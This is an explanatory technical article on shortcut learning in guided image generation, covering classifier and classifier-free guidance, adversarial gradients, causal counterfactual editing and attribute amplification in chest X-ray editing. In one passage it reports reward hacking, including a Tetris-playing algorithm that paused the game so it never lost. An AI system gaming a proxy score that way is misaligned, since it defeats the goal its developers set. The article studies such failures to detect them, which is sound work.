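# Shortcut learning in guided generative models and methods to detect it

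## Guided image generation and what counts as a shortcut

Guided image generation steers a generative model, a neural network that produces images, towards pictures with a chosen property. A common setup pairs this generator with a second network, the guiding predictor, which scores how likely an image is to have the property. The steering procedure then alters the image, or the generator itself, to raise that score. People use such systems to produce pictures of a named class, to edit photographs and, in medicine, to visualise how a patient's scan would look if one fact about the patient were different.

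Suppose a user submits a photograph of an unsmiling woman of about sixty with the request "make this face smile". The user wants the same woman, smiling. The guiding predictor is a classifier trained on photographs labelled "smiling" and "not smiling". The procedure works towards a high output from this classifier, which an image can produce without a smile. A shortcut is a change that achieves the target output from the guiding predictor without changing the requested attribute as asked.

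### How a classifier steers a diffusion model

The generator in most of this work is a diffusion model, which learns to undo noise. In training, an algorithm takes a photograph $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes the photograph with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 (a clean photograph) to about 0 (pure noise) as $t$ runs from 0 to $T$. The network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ receives the mixture and learns to predict the noise in it by minimizing squared error. Generation goes from noise to image, starting with pure noise $x_T$. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the sampler uses that prediction to compute the mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$ of a Gaussian distribution, from which it draws a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. A few hundred steps produce a finished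 image.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, describe the standard method for editing an existing photograph. It adds noise to the input only up to an intermediate step, enough to erase some detail, and runs the guided denoising from there. Adding more noise preserves less of the woman in the original photograph.

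The noise prediction has a second meaning. Up to a factor, it is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)\approx-\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Papers call this gradient the score of the distribution, which has nothing to do with the score that a predictor returns. It makes conditioning easy. Write $y$ for "smiling". Bayes' rule gives $p(x_t\mid y)=p(x_t)\,p(y\mid x_t)/p(y)$. Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to the image; $p(y)$ does not depend on the image and drops out:

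$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second is the gradient of a classifier's log-probability, which ordinary backpropagation computes. Adding it at each denoising step is classifier guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, built on earlier work to apply it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Their sampler keeps the variance of each step and shifts its mean:

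$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big)$$

The shift is approximate because the classifier's log-probability is nearly, but not exactly, linear over the short distance of one step. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its centre by $\Sigma$ times the slope without changing its width.

The factor $s$ is the guidance scale. Bayes' rule gives $s=1$, but when Dhariwal and Nichol used that setting with an unconditional ImageNet model, their classifier gave the finished samples about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, and the samples did not look like that class. Larger scales raised the probability to near 100% and produced recognisable animals. Scaling the gradient by $s$ amounts to replacing $p(y\mid x)$ with $p(y\mid x)^s$, which concentrates the samples where the classifier is most confident.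 Dhariwal and Nichol consider the result well founded once renormalised. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, disagree, citing a proof by Chao and colleagues that a scale other than 1 does not in general correspond to a valid probability density. In practice, $s$ controls how much weight the classifier has relative to the diffusion model, and users set it by looking at results.

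The classifier in the formula has to work on $x_t$, which is a heavily noised face for much of the process. An ordinary smile classifier is not trained on such images, so Dhariwal and Nichol train theirs on images at all the noise levels of the diffusion process. Papers often call such a classifier time-dependent. "Noise-trained" is plainer, and less ambiguous than "robust", which some papers use for this kind of classifier and others reserve for an adversarially robust one, trained on inputs with perturbations designed to fool it.

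Three standard measures describe the output of such systems. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the distance between the distributions of generated and real images in the feature space of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Lower FID is better. Precision measures fidelity as the share of generated images that fall within the region that real images occupy. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy. Guidance increases fidelity but reduces variety. When Dhariwal and Nichol guided a model that already received the class label, a guidance scale of 1 lowered FID from 10.94 to 4.59, raised precision from 0.69 to 0.82 and lowered recall from 0.63 to 0.52. At a scale of 10, precision was 0.88, recall was 0.32 and FID was 9.11.

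None of the three measures would show that the woman's smile is missing, because they compare populations of images, and a convincing picture of an unsmiling woman would not worsen their scores. FID also depends on a classifier's features, and Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, ask whether guidance improves such measures simply because it acts as an attack on classifiers.

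### Steering without a noise-trained classifier

Training a classifier on noisy images is a nuisance when good networks for clean images are free to download. Training-free guidance uses those. At each step it computes the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished picture,

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

feeds $\hat x_0$ to an off-the-shelf smile classifier, and carries the gradient of the classifier's loss back through both networks to $x_t$. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, spell out what the convenience costs. The exact formula averages the classifier's verdict over all the clean images that could lie behind $x_t$, whereas training-free guidance takes the verdict on their average. Early in the process many faces fit the noise, some smiling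 and some not, and their average is a blur unlike the photographs on which the classifier learned. Shen and colleagues show that the method does reliably lower the classifier's loss late in the process, which is a weaker achievement than sampling from $p(x\mid y)$, and a low loss can accompany a failed image.

Classifier-free guidance has no external classifier at all. Ho and Salimans train one diffusion network with the label and, by randomly blanking the label out, without it. At sampling time they extrapolate from the unconditional prediction through the conditional one:

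$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Here $w$ sets the guidance strength. The difference between the two predictions takes the place of a classifier gradient, since by Bayes' rule $p(x\mid y)/p(x)$ is proportional to $p(y\mid x)$. Because the method uses no actual classifier gradient, a step can't be interpreted as a gradient attack on an image classifier. *Generative Models* (2026) gives a reason why the images also tend to look better: a classifier can predict the label accurately from a small part of its input, while a conditional image model has to account for the whole picture. However, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) notes that the method requires training a conditional diffusion model, and training again for each new kind of condition.

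The remaining method, fine-tuning against a predictor, changes the generator's weights. The smile classifier scores the generator's edited faces, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the scores, usually with a penalty on other changes to keep the faces close to the originals. Guidance searches afresh for each high-scoring image and leaves the model unchanged, whereas after fine-tuning, whatever raised the score appears in every later image, even with the predictor switched off. The set-up resembles reinforcement learning, where the corresponding failure is called reward hacking. The proxy score used for training rises while the quality it stands for falls. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

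### Why a high score is not a causal change

Under Bayes' rule, any feature that makes a smile more probable in the data raises $p(y\mid x)$, however it relates to smiling. But "make this face smile" is a request for an intervention, and interventions follow different rules from conditioning on evidence.

A structural causal model makes the difference exact. As De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, set it out, each variable takes its value from a function of its direct causes and of noise from outside the model. For the face, three nodes are enough:

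smile → image ← age

The image is then $f(\text{smile},\text{age},u)$, where $u$ stands for everything else, such as identity, pose and lighting. No arrow joins smile and age, because smiling doesn't change a person's age. The two can still be correlated in a collection of photographs, for instance if the young faces come from holiday snapshots and the old ones from official portraits.

Suppose half the people in the collection are young, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old are smiling. Then 80% of the smiling faces are young. Setting the smile by intervention, written $do(\text{smile}:=1)$, overrides whatever normally determines who smiles and leaves age alone, so half the faces are still young. Classifier guidance at $s=1$ targets the conditional distribution $p(x\mid y)$, so it would generate mostly young faces even with a perfect classifier and a perfect diffusion model. Classifier-free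 guidance has the same target and so the same problem. For example, under heavy noise the mouth is illegible but grey hair may still be visible. The best possible noise-trained classifier would then use the hair, because in this collection it is real evidence about smiling.

A counterfactual image shows how a particular photograph would look had one attribute been different, such as a woman's smile. The textbook procedure has three steps. Abduction infers $u$ from the photograph, which fixes the woman's identity and the lighting. Action sets the smile. Prediction recomputes the image with the same $u$ and the same age. Everything the smile causes should change, including the cheeks and the skin beside the eyes, and everything else should stay the same.

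When one attribute causes another, editing the first should also change the second. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a collection of mostly older men and younger women, in which age causes grey hair. A naive request to make a woman older may wrongly turn her into a man or leave her hair brown. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions that also change the attributes affected by the edit from partial interventions, which change a single attribute and hold the others fixed. Anyone judging an edit has to know which kind the user asked for. Both kinds can be tested for effectiveness, which is how often the intervention produces an image with the requested value.

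Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and labels do not determine the correct counterfactual image, even when the causal graph is also known. Someone therefore has to specify which features matter and must stay unchanged.

### Genuine changes, adversarial changes and wrong visible changes

When the classifier's output for the woman's photograph jumps from "not smiling" to "smiling", one of three things has usually happened.

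The change may be genuine, with the corners of her mouth raised, her cheeks and eyes changed to match, and her identity and age of sixty preserved. Even then, a judge needs the causal graph, because smiling creases the skin beside the eyes, so new creases there don't prove that the edit has aged her.

The edit may be an adversarial change, a pattern of small pixel differences that changes the classifier's output while a human viewer still sees the same unsmiling woman. The usual goal of counterfactual editing favors such changes. Oueslati and colleagues write that goal as the sum of two penalties, one for missing the target label and one for distance from the original. An adversarial change keeps both low, often with a smaller total than a real smile would produce, because a real smile alters many pixels. The adversarial change is implausible, but neither penalty measures plausibility.

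The change can also be visible but wrong, as when the woman looks thirty and her mouth has not moved. In a milder form, she does smile but also looks twenty years younger. This pattern, in which attributes that should have stayed fixed are strengthened along with, or instead of, the requested one, is called attribute amplification. Real images can mix the types, with half a smile, slightly smoother skin and an invisible pattern that provides the rest of the increase in score. If the score never rises, the edit has failed without taking a shortcut, and the system's log will show the failure.

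### A biased predictor and an exploited one

Two different faults can lie behind a shortcut, and discussions often run them together.

In one, the predictor has learned a spurious cue. Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Their examples involve no generator. A network that recognises cows on grass misses them on a beach. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. In the imaginary photograph collection, a "smile" classifier that looked only at age would be right 80% of the time. A test set from the same source would not expose the problem,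 but photographs of smiling old people and unsmiling young people would.

In the other, the predictor may be accurate on every photograph it is given, and the fault appears only when an optimiser exploits it. Training constrains a classifier's outputs on the training images but barely constrains its gradients. Kawar and colleagues reproduce Srinivas and Fleuret's proof that a classifier's input gradients can be manipulated arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, and extend it to noise-trained classifiers. Guidance uses those gradients. It also leads to images far from any photograph, where a classifier can be confident without good reason. Geirhos and colleagues note that the images networks confidently label "guitar" include many that look like white noise to people.

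The two faults can combine. If a classifier relies on age to detect smiles, the generator can raise the smile score by changing the face's apparent age, and optimisation then pushes that change well beyond anything in the training photographs. The boundary between the faults is also blurred, since Geirhos and colleagues interpret adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning, with the classifier relying on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. The distinction still matters when repairing the system. Balancing the photographs so that old and young people smile equally often removes the age cue but does not by itself correct arbitrary gradients. Similarly, good results on real photographs, including photographs of older people laughing, rule out reliance on age but not arbitrary gradients.

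## How an image can satisfy the predictor through changes nobody can see

A smile classifier's output depends on every pixel of the photograph, including the thousands that show wallpaper, hair and forehead. Each of those pixels has only a slight influence, but an optimiser with access to the gradient can nudge all of them at once, each in the direction that raises the output. Together, these nudges can change the output a lot while the picture looks the same.

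### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Consider a classifier that takes 10,000 pixel brightnesses $x_i$ between 0 and 1, together with a number $v$ for how far the mouth turns up. (In a real photograph the mouth consists of pixels too, but keeping $v$ apart makes the arithmetic easier.) It computes

$$z=2v+0.06\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}c_i\,x_i+b$$

Each $c_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Training fixed these signs, and they form no pattern a person would recognise. The total $z$ is the logit, and the classifier's probability for "smiling" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $b$ is set so that the photograph of the unsmiling woman has $z=-2$, a probability of 0.12. If a full smile raises $v$ by 2, it adds 4 to the logit and brings the probability to 0.88, so the classifier responds correctly to a real smile.

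Now take one gradient step of size 0.1, which moves each quantity by 0.1 times the slope of the logit in that quantity.

| | Slope of the logit | Movement | Gain in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth, $v$ | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| One pixel | ±0.06 | ±0.006 | 0.00036 |
| All 10,000 pixels | | | 3.6 |

The predictor's logit rises from −2 to +2 and its probability from 0.12 to 0.88, as much as a real smile would have raised them. The woman's expression has moved only a tenth of the way to a smile, which accounts for 10% of the gain. The other 90% comes from pixel changes of 0.006, about one and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

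The pixels account for most of the gain because the gain from a gradient step is the step size times the sum of the squared slopes. The mouth contributes $2^2=4$ to that sum, and the pixels contribute $10{,}000\times0.06^2=36$, or 90%. Doubling the width and height of the image at the same weights would raise the pixels' contribution to 144, or 97% of the gain.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.006 at random, the effects on the logit mostly cancel, and it typically shifts by about 0.036, a hundredth of the shift caused by the coordinated pattern. Testing the classifier on slightly grainy photographs would therefore not expose the weakness.

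A second classifier that gives the mouth the same weight, but whose pixel weights have unrelated signs, responds to the pattern as it would to random noise. Its logit rises from −2 to about −1.6, a probability of about 0.17, which is reasonable for an image with a tenth of a smile. Real classifiers trained on similar photographs may share some of these signs, and the pattern would then partly transfer between them.

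Guidance follows the gradient of the log-probability rather than of the logit. For this classifier the two differ only by a factor of $1-p$: $\nabla\log p=(1-p)\,\nabla z$. This factor leaves the direction and the 90-to-10 split unchanged, but it shrinks the gradient as the probability rises. By the time the logit reaches +4, the probability is 0.98 and the gradient is about 2% of its initial size, but the mouth has completed only 15% of a smile. The invisible pattern has supplied most of the score and, by raising the probability, has also shrunk the gradient that could have produced the rest of the smile.

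### What training does to the gradient

Nothing so far shows that real networks have weights like these. Kawar and colleagues base their case against ordinary classifier guidance on a theoretical argument that training does nothing to prevent bad gradients. They take this argument from *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020). The argument has two versions, and the one Kawar and colleagues reproduce does not apply to guidance.

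That version concerns a network with one logit $f_i(x)$ per class and a softmax output, $p_i=e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities, the loss and the accuracy stay the same on every image, noisy or clean. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any function, two networks with identical behaviour can have completely different logit gradients.

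The gradient that guidance uses is a different one:

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j$$

Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and subtracts $\sum_j p_j\nabla g=\nabla g$ in the second, so the shift cancels here too. Srinivas and Fleuret point this out when they distinguish the gradients of logits from the gradients of the loss, which their observation doesn't affect. Kawar and colleagues define their classifier's outputs as log-probabilities, but their proof needs unnormalised logits, since log-probabilities with an arbitrary $g$ added are no longer log-probabilities. The proof shows that raw logits make poor guides, which matters for a system that maximises a logit directly, but it doesn't show that classifier guidance follows arbitrary gradients. Adversarial training, which Kawar and colleagues propose as the cure, wouldn't detect this shift either,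 because its attacks follow the gradient of the loss.

The second version, in an appendix of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper, does apply to guidance. It adds a ripple of height $\varepsilon$ and frequency $m$ to the loss, such as $\varepsilon\sin(m\sum_i x_i)$. The loss on any image changes by at most $\varepsilon$, while the slope in each pixel can change by as much as $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $m=1000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but the gradient can be off by 1 in every pixel, over sixteen times the pixel slope in the smile example. Training on noisy images doesn't exclude the ripple, because it raises the loss on those images by at most 0.001 too.

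A classifier can therefore have a low loss and a useless gradient, so good test accuracy is not evidence that it can guide generation. The ripple can send a guidance step the wrong way, but it cannot explain a high score on a failed image, because following it from crest to trough improves the loss by only 0.002. In the smile example, by contrast, the pixel pattern raises the logit by 3.6 because it follows a long, steady slope. Many experiments on adversarial examples show that trained networks contain such slopes.

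Classifiers with similar accuracy can have gradients that lead to very different images. Srinivas and Fleuret trained several versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in a hundred classes. The ordinary version reached 78.0% accuracy, a version with a penalty designed to spoil its gradients reached 74.9%, and one with a penalty on the size of its gradients reached 76.6%. Starting from random inputs, they followed each network's gradients to increase its logit for a chosen class, then had an independently trained classifier label the results. It recognised the intended class in 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 16% of those from the spoiled one and 80% of those from the one with small gradients. These percentages may not carry over to guided diffusion, because none of the images looked realistic and the experiment used logits, whose gradients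 the arbitrary shift $g$ can distort.

### A low loss and no bird

Shen and colleagues observed this failure in training-free guidance. They used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on clean photographs, to steer an ImageNet diffusion model towards the class "indigo bird". They plotted the classifier's loss at every denoising step and, for reference, computed its loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. In a run that produced the bird, the loss oscillated early on and then fell quickly. A run that failed to produce the bird also ended at a low loss, so both runs would have looked successful from the loss curve alone.

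These are two hand-picked runs for one class, so they prove that the failure occurs and say nothing about how often. Shen and colleagues attribute it to adversarial gradients, and they back the diagnosis with a second experiment that leaves the diffusion model out altogether. Starting from an image with a random background, they took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch" with each of three classifiers:

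- An off-the-shelf ResNet-50 produced patterns in which neither bird is recognisable.
- A noise-trained classifier, with its noise-level input running from high to low over the 1,000 steps, produced images that resemble the target.
- An adversarially robust classifier produced markedly more vivid versions of the same birds.

The comparison fits the diagnosis, since training-free guidance uses the same kind of off-the-shelf network. But it covers only two classes and was judged by eye, and a recognisable bird in the accumulated gradient could still have an invisible pattern on top of it. Kawar and colleagues found such a pattern when they plotted the gradients of Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier on real photographs. These gradients contained considerably more adversarial noise, and showed the object less clearly, than those of an adversarially robust classifier that was also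 trained on noisy images.

Why should training on noise help at all? Shen and colleagues answer with a bound on how steep a loss can be after averaging over noise. Take any loss $\ell$ that never exceeds $C$ in size, however jagged it is, and average it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat\ell(x)=\mathbb E_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

The averaged loss is Lipschitz with constant $\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so moving the image a distance $d$ changes $\hat\ell$ by at most that constant times $d$. This is because two images that are close together compared with the noise have similar noisy versions, and therefore similar average losses. Shen and colleagues also bound how fast the gradient can change. They give the constant as $2C/\sigma$, but the integral in their proof comes to $2C/\sigma^2$, so this bound weakens faster than the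 first as the noise decreases.

The bound protects only weakly against invisible patterns. The pattern on the woman's face moves the image a distance of $0.006\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.6$ and, together with the tenth of a smile, lowers the loss by 2.0. The loss is capped here at $C=10$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005. With the heaviest noise in the diffusion process, $\sigma=1$, the bound allows a drop of 4.8 over that distance, more than the actual drop of 2.0. At $\sigma=0.01$ it allows a drop of almost 480, which does not restrict a loss that cannot exceed 10.

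The bound also describes an average over noise, but a noise-trained classifier is a single network that the sampler evaluates at one noisy image per step. The network could still contain the ripple from the previous argument, although averaging over noise of 0.01 would flatten it completely. The proposition explains why noise should make gradients smoother, and the pictures suggest that it does in practice, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that a noise-trained classifier will have smooth gradients.

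Training on images with enough noise should improve the smile classifier by reducing its pixel weights. If every pixel carries noise of standard deviation 0.5, the signed pixel sum changes the logit by about 3, nearly as much as a full smile does. Training on such images would push the pixel weights down because they make the classifier's answers erratic. With noise of 0.01, the logit changes by only 0.06, so training would do little to reduce the weights.

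### Why the diffusion model lets some patterns through

Diffusion models learn what photographs look like, so their denoising steps largely remove anything that doesn't belong in one. Suppose the diffusion model's images follow a Gaussian distribution and the classifier's log-probability has a constant slope. Guidance then shifts the average image in each direction by the guidance scale times the slope times the variance of the images in that direction. If the pixel pattern has a hundredth of the variance that mouths have, its contribution to the gain falls from 36 to 0.36 while the smile's stays at 4, so 92% of the gain comes from the smile.

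The protection depends on that ratio. If the pattern has a ninth of the mouth's variance, the pattern and the smile contribute equally. Photographs naturally vary in fine details such as pores, strands of hair and camera grain, so a face with slightly different grain is about as probable as the original. If the pattern stays within the ordinary variation of grain, the diffusion model still assigns a high probability to the resulting image, which shows an unsmiling woman.

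In training-free guidance the filter has an explicit form. Shen and colleagues show that, for a perfect denoiser, carrying the classifier's gradient back through the diffusion model multiplies it by a covariance matrix, up to a factor that depends on the noise level:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\ell\ \propto\ \mathrm{Cov}[x_0\mid x_t]\;\nabla_{\hat x_0}\ell$$

The matrix describes how the clean images that could have produced the current noisy one differ from each other. It suppresses changes to features those images share and spreads a change in one place to whatever tends to vary with it.

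The effect is easiest to see in a case without a classifier. Shen and colleagues guided a diffusion model of human motion so that a walk would end at a given spot, which means the loss depends only on the last frame. One existing method skips backpropagation through the diffusion model and applies the gradient directly to the clean estimate. It pushed the last frame towards the target but gave the earlier frames no guidance, and it failed to steer the walk there. Including the covariance extended the guidance to the whole walk, because a person's position in one frame varies with their position in the frames before it.

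On a face, the same mechanism should lift the cheeks along with the corners of the mouth. It weakens the pattern but does not remove it completely. While the fine texture of the skin is still undetermined, the covariance in those directions is positive, which lets a scaled-down pattern through. A real denoiser is also only an approximation, and its errors enter the gradient along with the classifier's. Guidance with a noise-trained classifier lacks this explicit filter because its gradient never passes through the diffusion model, so it relies on later denoising steps to remove the pattern. *NatADiff* (2025) shows that diffusion models can produce images that classifiers get wrong. Its method steers towards such images on purpose and succeeds more often at higher guidance strength.

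### Guidance scale and timestep

Guidance aims for images with a high value of $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$, so a larger guidance scale $s$ lets the same gain in classifier score offset a larger drop in the image's probability under the diffusion model. The step in the smile example raises the classifier's log-probability by 2.0. At $s=1$, that gain offsets a drop in $p(x)$ by a factor of $e^{2}\approx7$. At $s=10$, it offsets a drop by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so patterns well outside the normal range of camera grain can still increase the product.

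A guidance scale can also be too low. At a scale of 1, Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional model failed to produce the requested class, and a larger scale fixed the problem. But a larger scale strengthens the pattern as well as the requested attribute. With the small classifier, ten logit steps like the one above would move the mouth by 2, a full smile, and each pixel by 0.06, about 15 brightness steps, which is enough to be visible as grain.

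A high guidance scale distorts the result even when the classifier is perfect. Ho and Salimans computed guided distributions exactly for three classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions. As they raised the scale, each cloud lost its round shape and moved away from the others, towards regions where the class is most certain. Most of its probability mass also became concentrated in a small area. Their ImageNet samples at high scales have oversaturated colours, although they used no external classifier. Odd-looking images at a high scale are therefore not proof of an adversarial change.

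Srinivas and Fleuret also note that when a classifier already labels an image with confidence, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, and random irregularities left over from training can easily outweigh the remaining signal. A large guidance scale multiplies the signal and the irregularities equally, so late in a run, when the score is already high, the sampler may be amplifying little besides the irregularities.

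A faint pattern added early in denoising is unlikely to survive, because each early step changes the image a great deal and later steps redraw all the fine detail. In the last steps, the layout of the face is settled, so guidance can change little besides texture, and few steps remain that could remove a pattern. By then, a classifier trained on noisy images has also lost most of the benefit of that training, because the images are nearly clean.

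Shen and colleagues' guarantee that the loss falls late in training-free guidance also supports this. Their proof requires small diffusion steps, because a large step can undo what the gradient achieved. It also assumes that the loss has no flat spots nearby where the gradient vanishes before the loss does. The guarantee thus covers the phase in which invisible changes are easiest to make. A score that rises only at the end does not reliably indicate a shortcut, because the loss also fell late and rapidly for the successful indigo bird.

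### When a classifier also measures the result

The usual measures of image quality depend on neural networks. FID uses Inception-v3, and so does the Inception score, which is higher when that classifier confidently assigns each image to a class and the set as a whole covers many classes. Ho and Salimans worried that guidance might improve such measures by attacking classifiers, because the sampler repeatedly steps along a classifier's gradient, as an attacker would. They were also suspicious because these steps resemble the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator already known to score well on classifier-based measures.

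Ho and Salimans tested guidance without a classifier. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, classifier-free guidance of strength 0.3 lowered FID from 7.27 to 2.43 and raised the Inception score from 82 to 158. The best FID of Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model was 2.97. At strength 4, the Inception score reached 421 but FID worsened to 21.5, a trade-off of the same shape as under classifier guidance. Ho and Salimans add that their sampler's steps are in general not the gradient of any classifier, because they come from the difference between two unconstrained network outputs, which need not be the gradient of any function.

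So guidance can improve both measures without attacking a classifier. The experiment doesn't settle whether the improvement under *classifier* guidance is partly adversarial, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. If it is, patterns made for the guiding classifier must also work on Inception-v3, a different network. Kawar and colleagues therefore compare the process to a black-box attack, which is made without access to the target's gradients. If the two networks' pixel signs were unrelated, as in the smile example, the patterns would barely affect Inception-v3.

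*GLIDE* (2021), which introduced a text-to-image diffusion model, compared classifier-free guidance with guidance by CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much further, but human raters judged the images from classifier-free guidance to be both higher in quality and closer to the prompt. *GLIDE* hypothesizes that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used in the evaluation. That is plausible, but the scores and ratings would differ in the same way if CLIP guidance had filled the images with plainly visible features that CLIP scores highly and people don't want.

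## Visible changes that satisfy the predictor but are the wrong change

Many shortcuts are visible, as when an edit meant to make a sixty-year-old woman smile makes her look thirty instead, still without a smile. People can catch such a change more easily than an invisible pattern, provided they know what should have stayed the same.

### Correlated attributes

Patients with heart disease are more likely to have pacemakers, so a classifier can detect heart disease fairly well by responding to the pacemaker. Weng, Pegios and colleagues give this example in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2024) and note that such shortcuts are common in medical imaging, where treatments and clinical annotations correlate with the disease label. Suppose this classifier guides an editor that has to show how a healthy patient's X-ray would look with heart disease. The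 editor can raise the classifier's score by drawing in a pacemaker while the heart in the image still looks healthy.

Image-editing models that use no external classifier can also rely on spurious correlations and dataset artefacts. In *Leveraging Vision Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image Attribute Relationships*, Kumar (2025) fine-tuned vision-language models to edit images and found failures that reveal this reliance.

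An obvious defence is to give the generator each attribute as a separate input, so that a user can change the disease while holding age, sex and race at their recorded values. This defence has a weakness, and the usual fix introduces another kind of wrong change.

### Fine-tuning a generator against attribute predictors

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use a hierarchical variational autoencoder as their generator. Its encoder compresses an image into codes at several levels of detail, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the codes and the attributes. To make a counterfactual image, they keep the codes and change an attribute. But the codes can also carry information about that attribute, so the decoder may rebuild the original image despite the change.

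Their repair is counterfactual fine-tuning. It starts from the requirement that the finished image $\tilde x$ should carry information about the value $a$ that the intervention set. Mutual information $I(a;\tilde x)$ measures this, and a predictor $q$ supplies a lower bound:

$$I(a;\tilde x)\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[\log q(a\mid\tilde x)\big]+H(a)$$

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues first train the generator and one predictor per attribute on real images, then freeze the predictors. Next, they draw random attribute values, generate the counterfactual images and adjust the autoencoder's weights to raise the predictors' log-probabilities. This raises the bound, because the entropy $H(a)$ depends only on how the procedure draws the values. A constraint keeps the autoencoder's fit to real images from getting worse.

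They measure effectiveness with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a predictor ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On chest X-rays, fine-tuning raised the AUC for race from 0.584 to 0.867 after interventions on race, and the AUC for disease from 0.724 to 0.982 after interventions on disease.

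These gains are large, but De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured them with the same predictors they had used to fine-tune the generator. The bound also does not depend on how the information appears in the image. An invisible pattern or a grossly exaggerated symptom can carry as much information about the disease as a realistic symptom. The constraint does not help much because it applies to real images, not counterfactual ones.

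### How hard labels exaggerate what should stay fixed

Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) examined how this fine-tuning affects attributes that nobody asked to change in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*. They trained on 62,336 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) as the disease. Their causal graph treats race, sex and disease as independent, so an intervention on one should not change the other two. The table gives the AUC, in percent, of attribute predictors trained on real X-rays.

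| Intervention on | Fine-tuning | Race | Sex | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (real X-rays) | | 93.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Race | None | 68.9 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Race | Hard labels | 99.0 | 99.7 | 96.4 |
| Race | Soft labels | 98.7 | 99.5 | 94.3 |
| Sex | None | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Sex | Hard labels | 97.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Sex | Soft labels | 93.3 | 99.7 | 94.5 |
| Disease | None | 93.7 | 99.2 | 70.6 |
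| Disease | Hard labels | 97.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Disease | Soft labels | 93.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 |

After the original fine-tuning ("hard labels"), an intervention on sex raises the AUC for disease to 97.8, compared with 94.2 on real X-rays. This increase is a sign of unwanted changes, because real patients include borderline cases that the predictor gets wrong, and the generator has turned some of those into clear cases. For example, a healthy man's X-ray, edited to show a woman, may also look healthier than the original.

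Xia and colleagues explain the effect with the example of a patient who has a mild effusion. The recorded label is 1, and the predictor gives the real X-ray a disease probability of 0.65. When the user changes the patient's race, the hard-label objective keeps the target disease probability at 1. Its loss on this attribute is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the predicted disease probability. The loss is 0.43 when $q = 0.65$ and 0.05 when $q = 0.95$, so the optimiser can lower it by 0.38 by making the effusion worse, even though the user changed only race.

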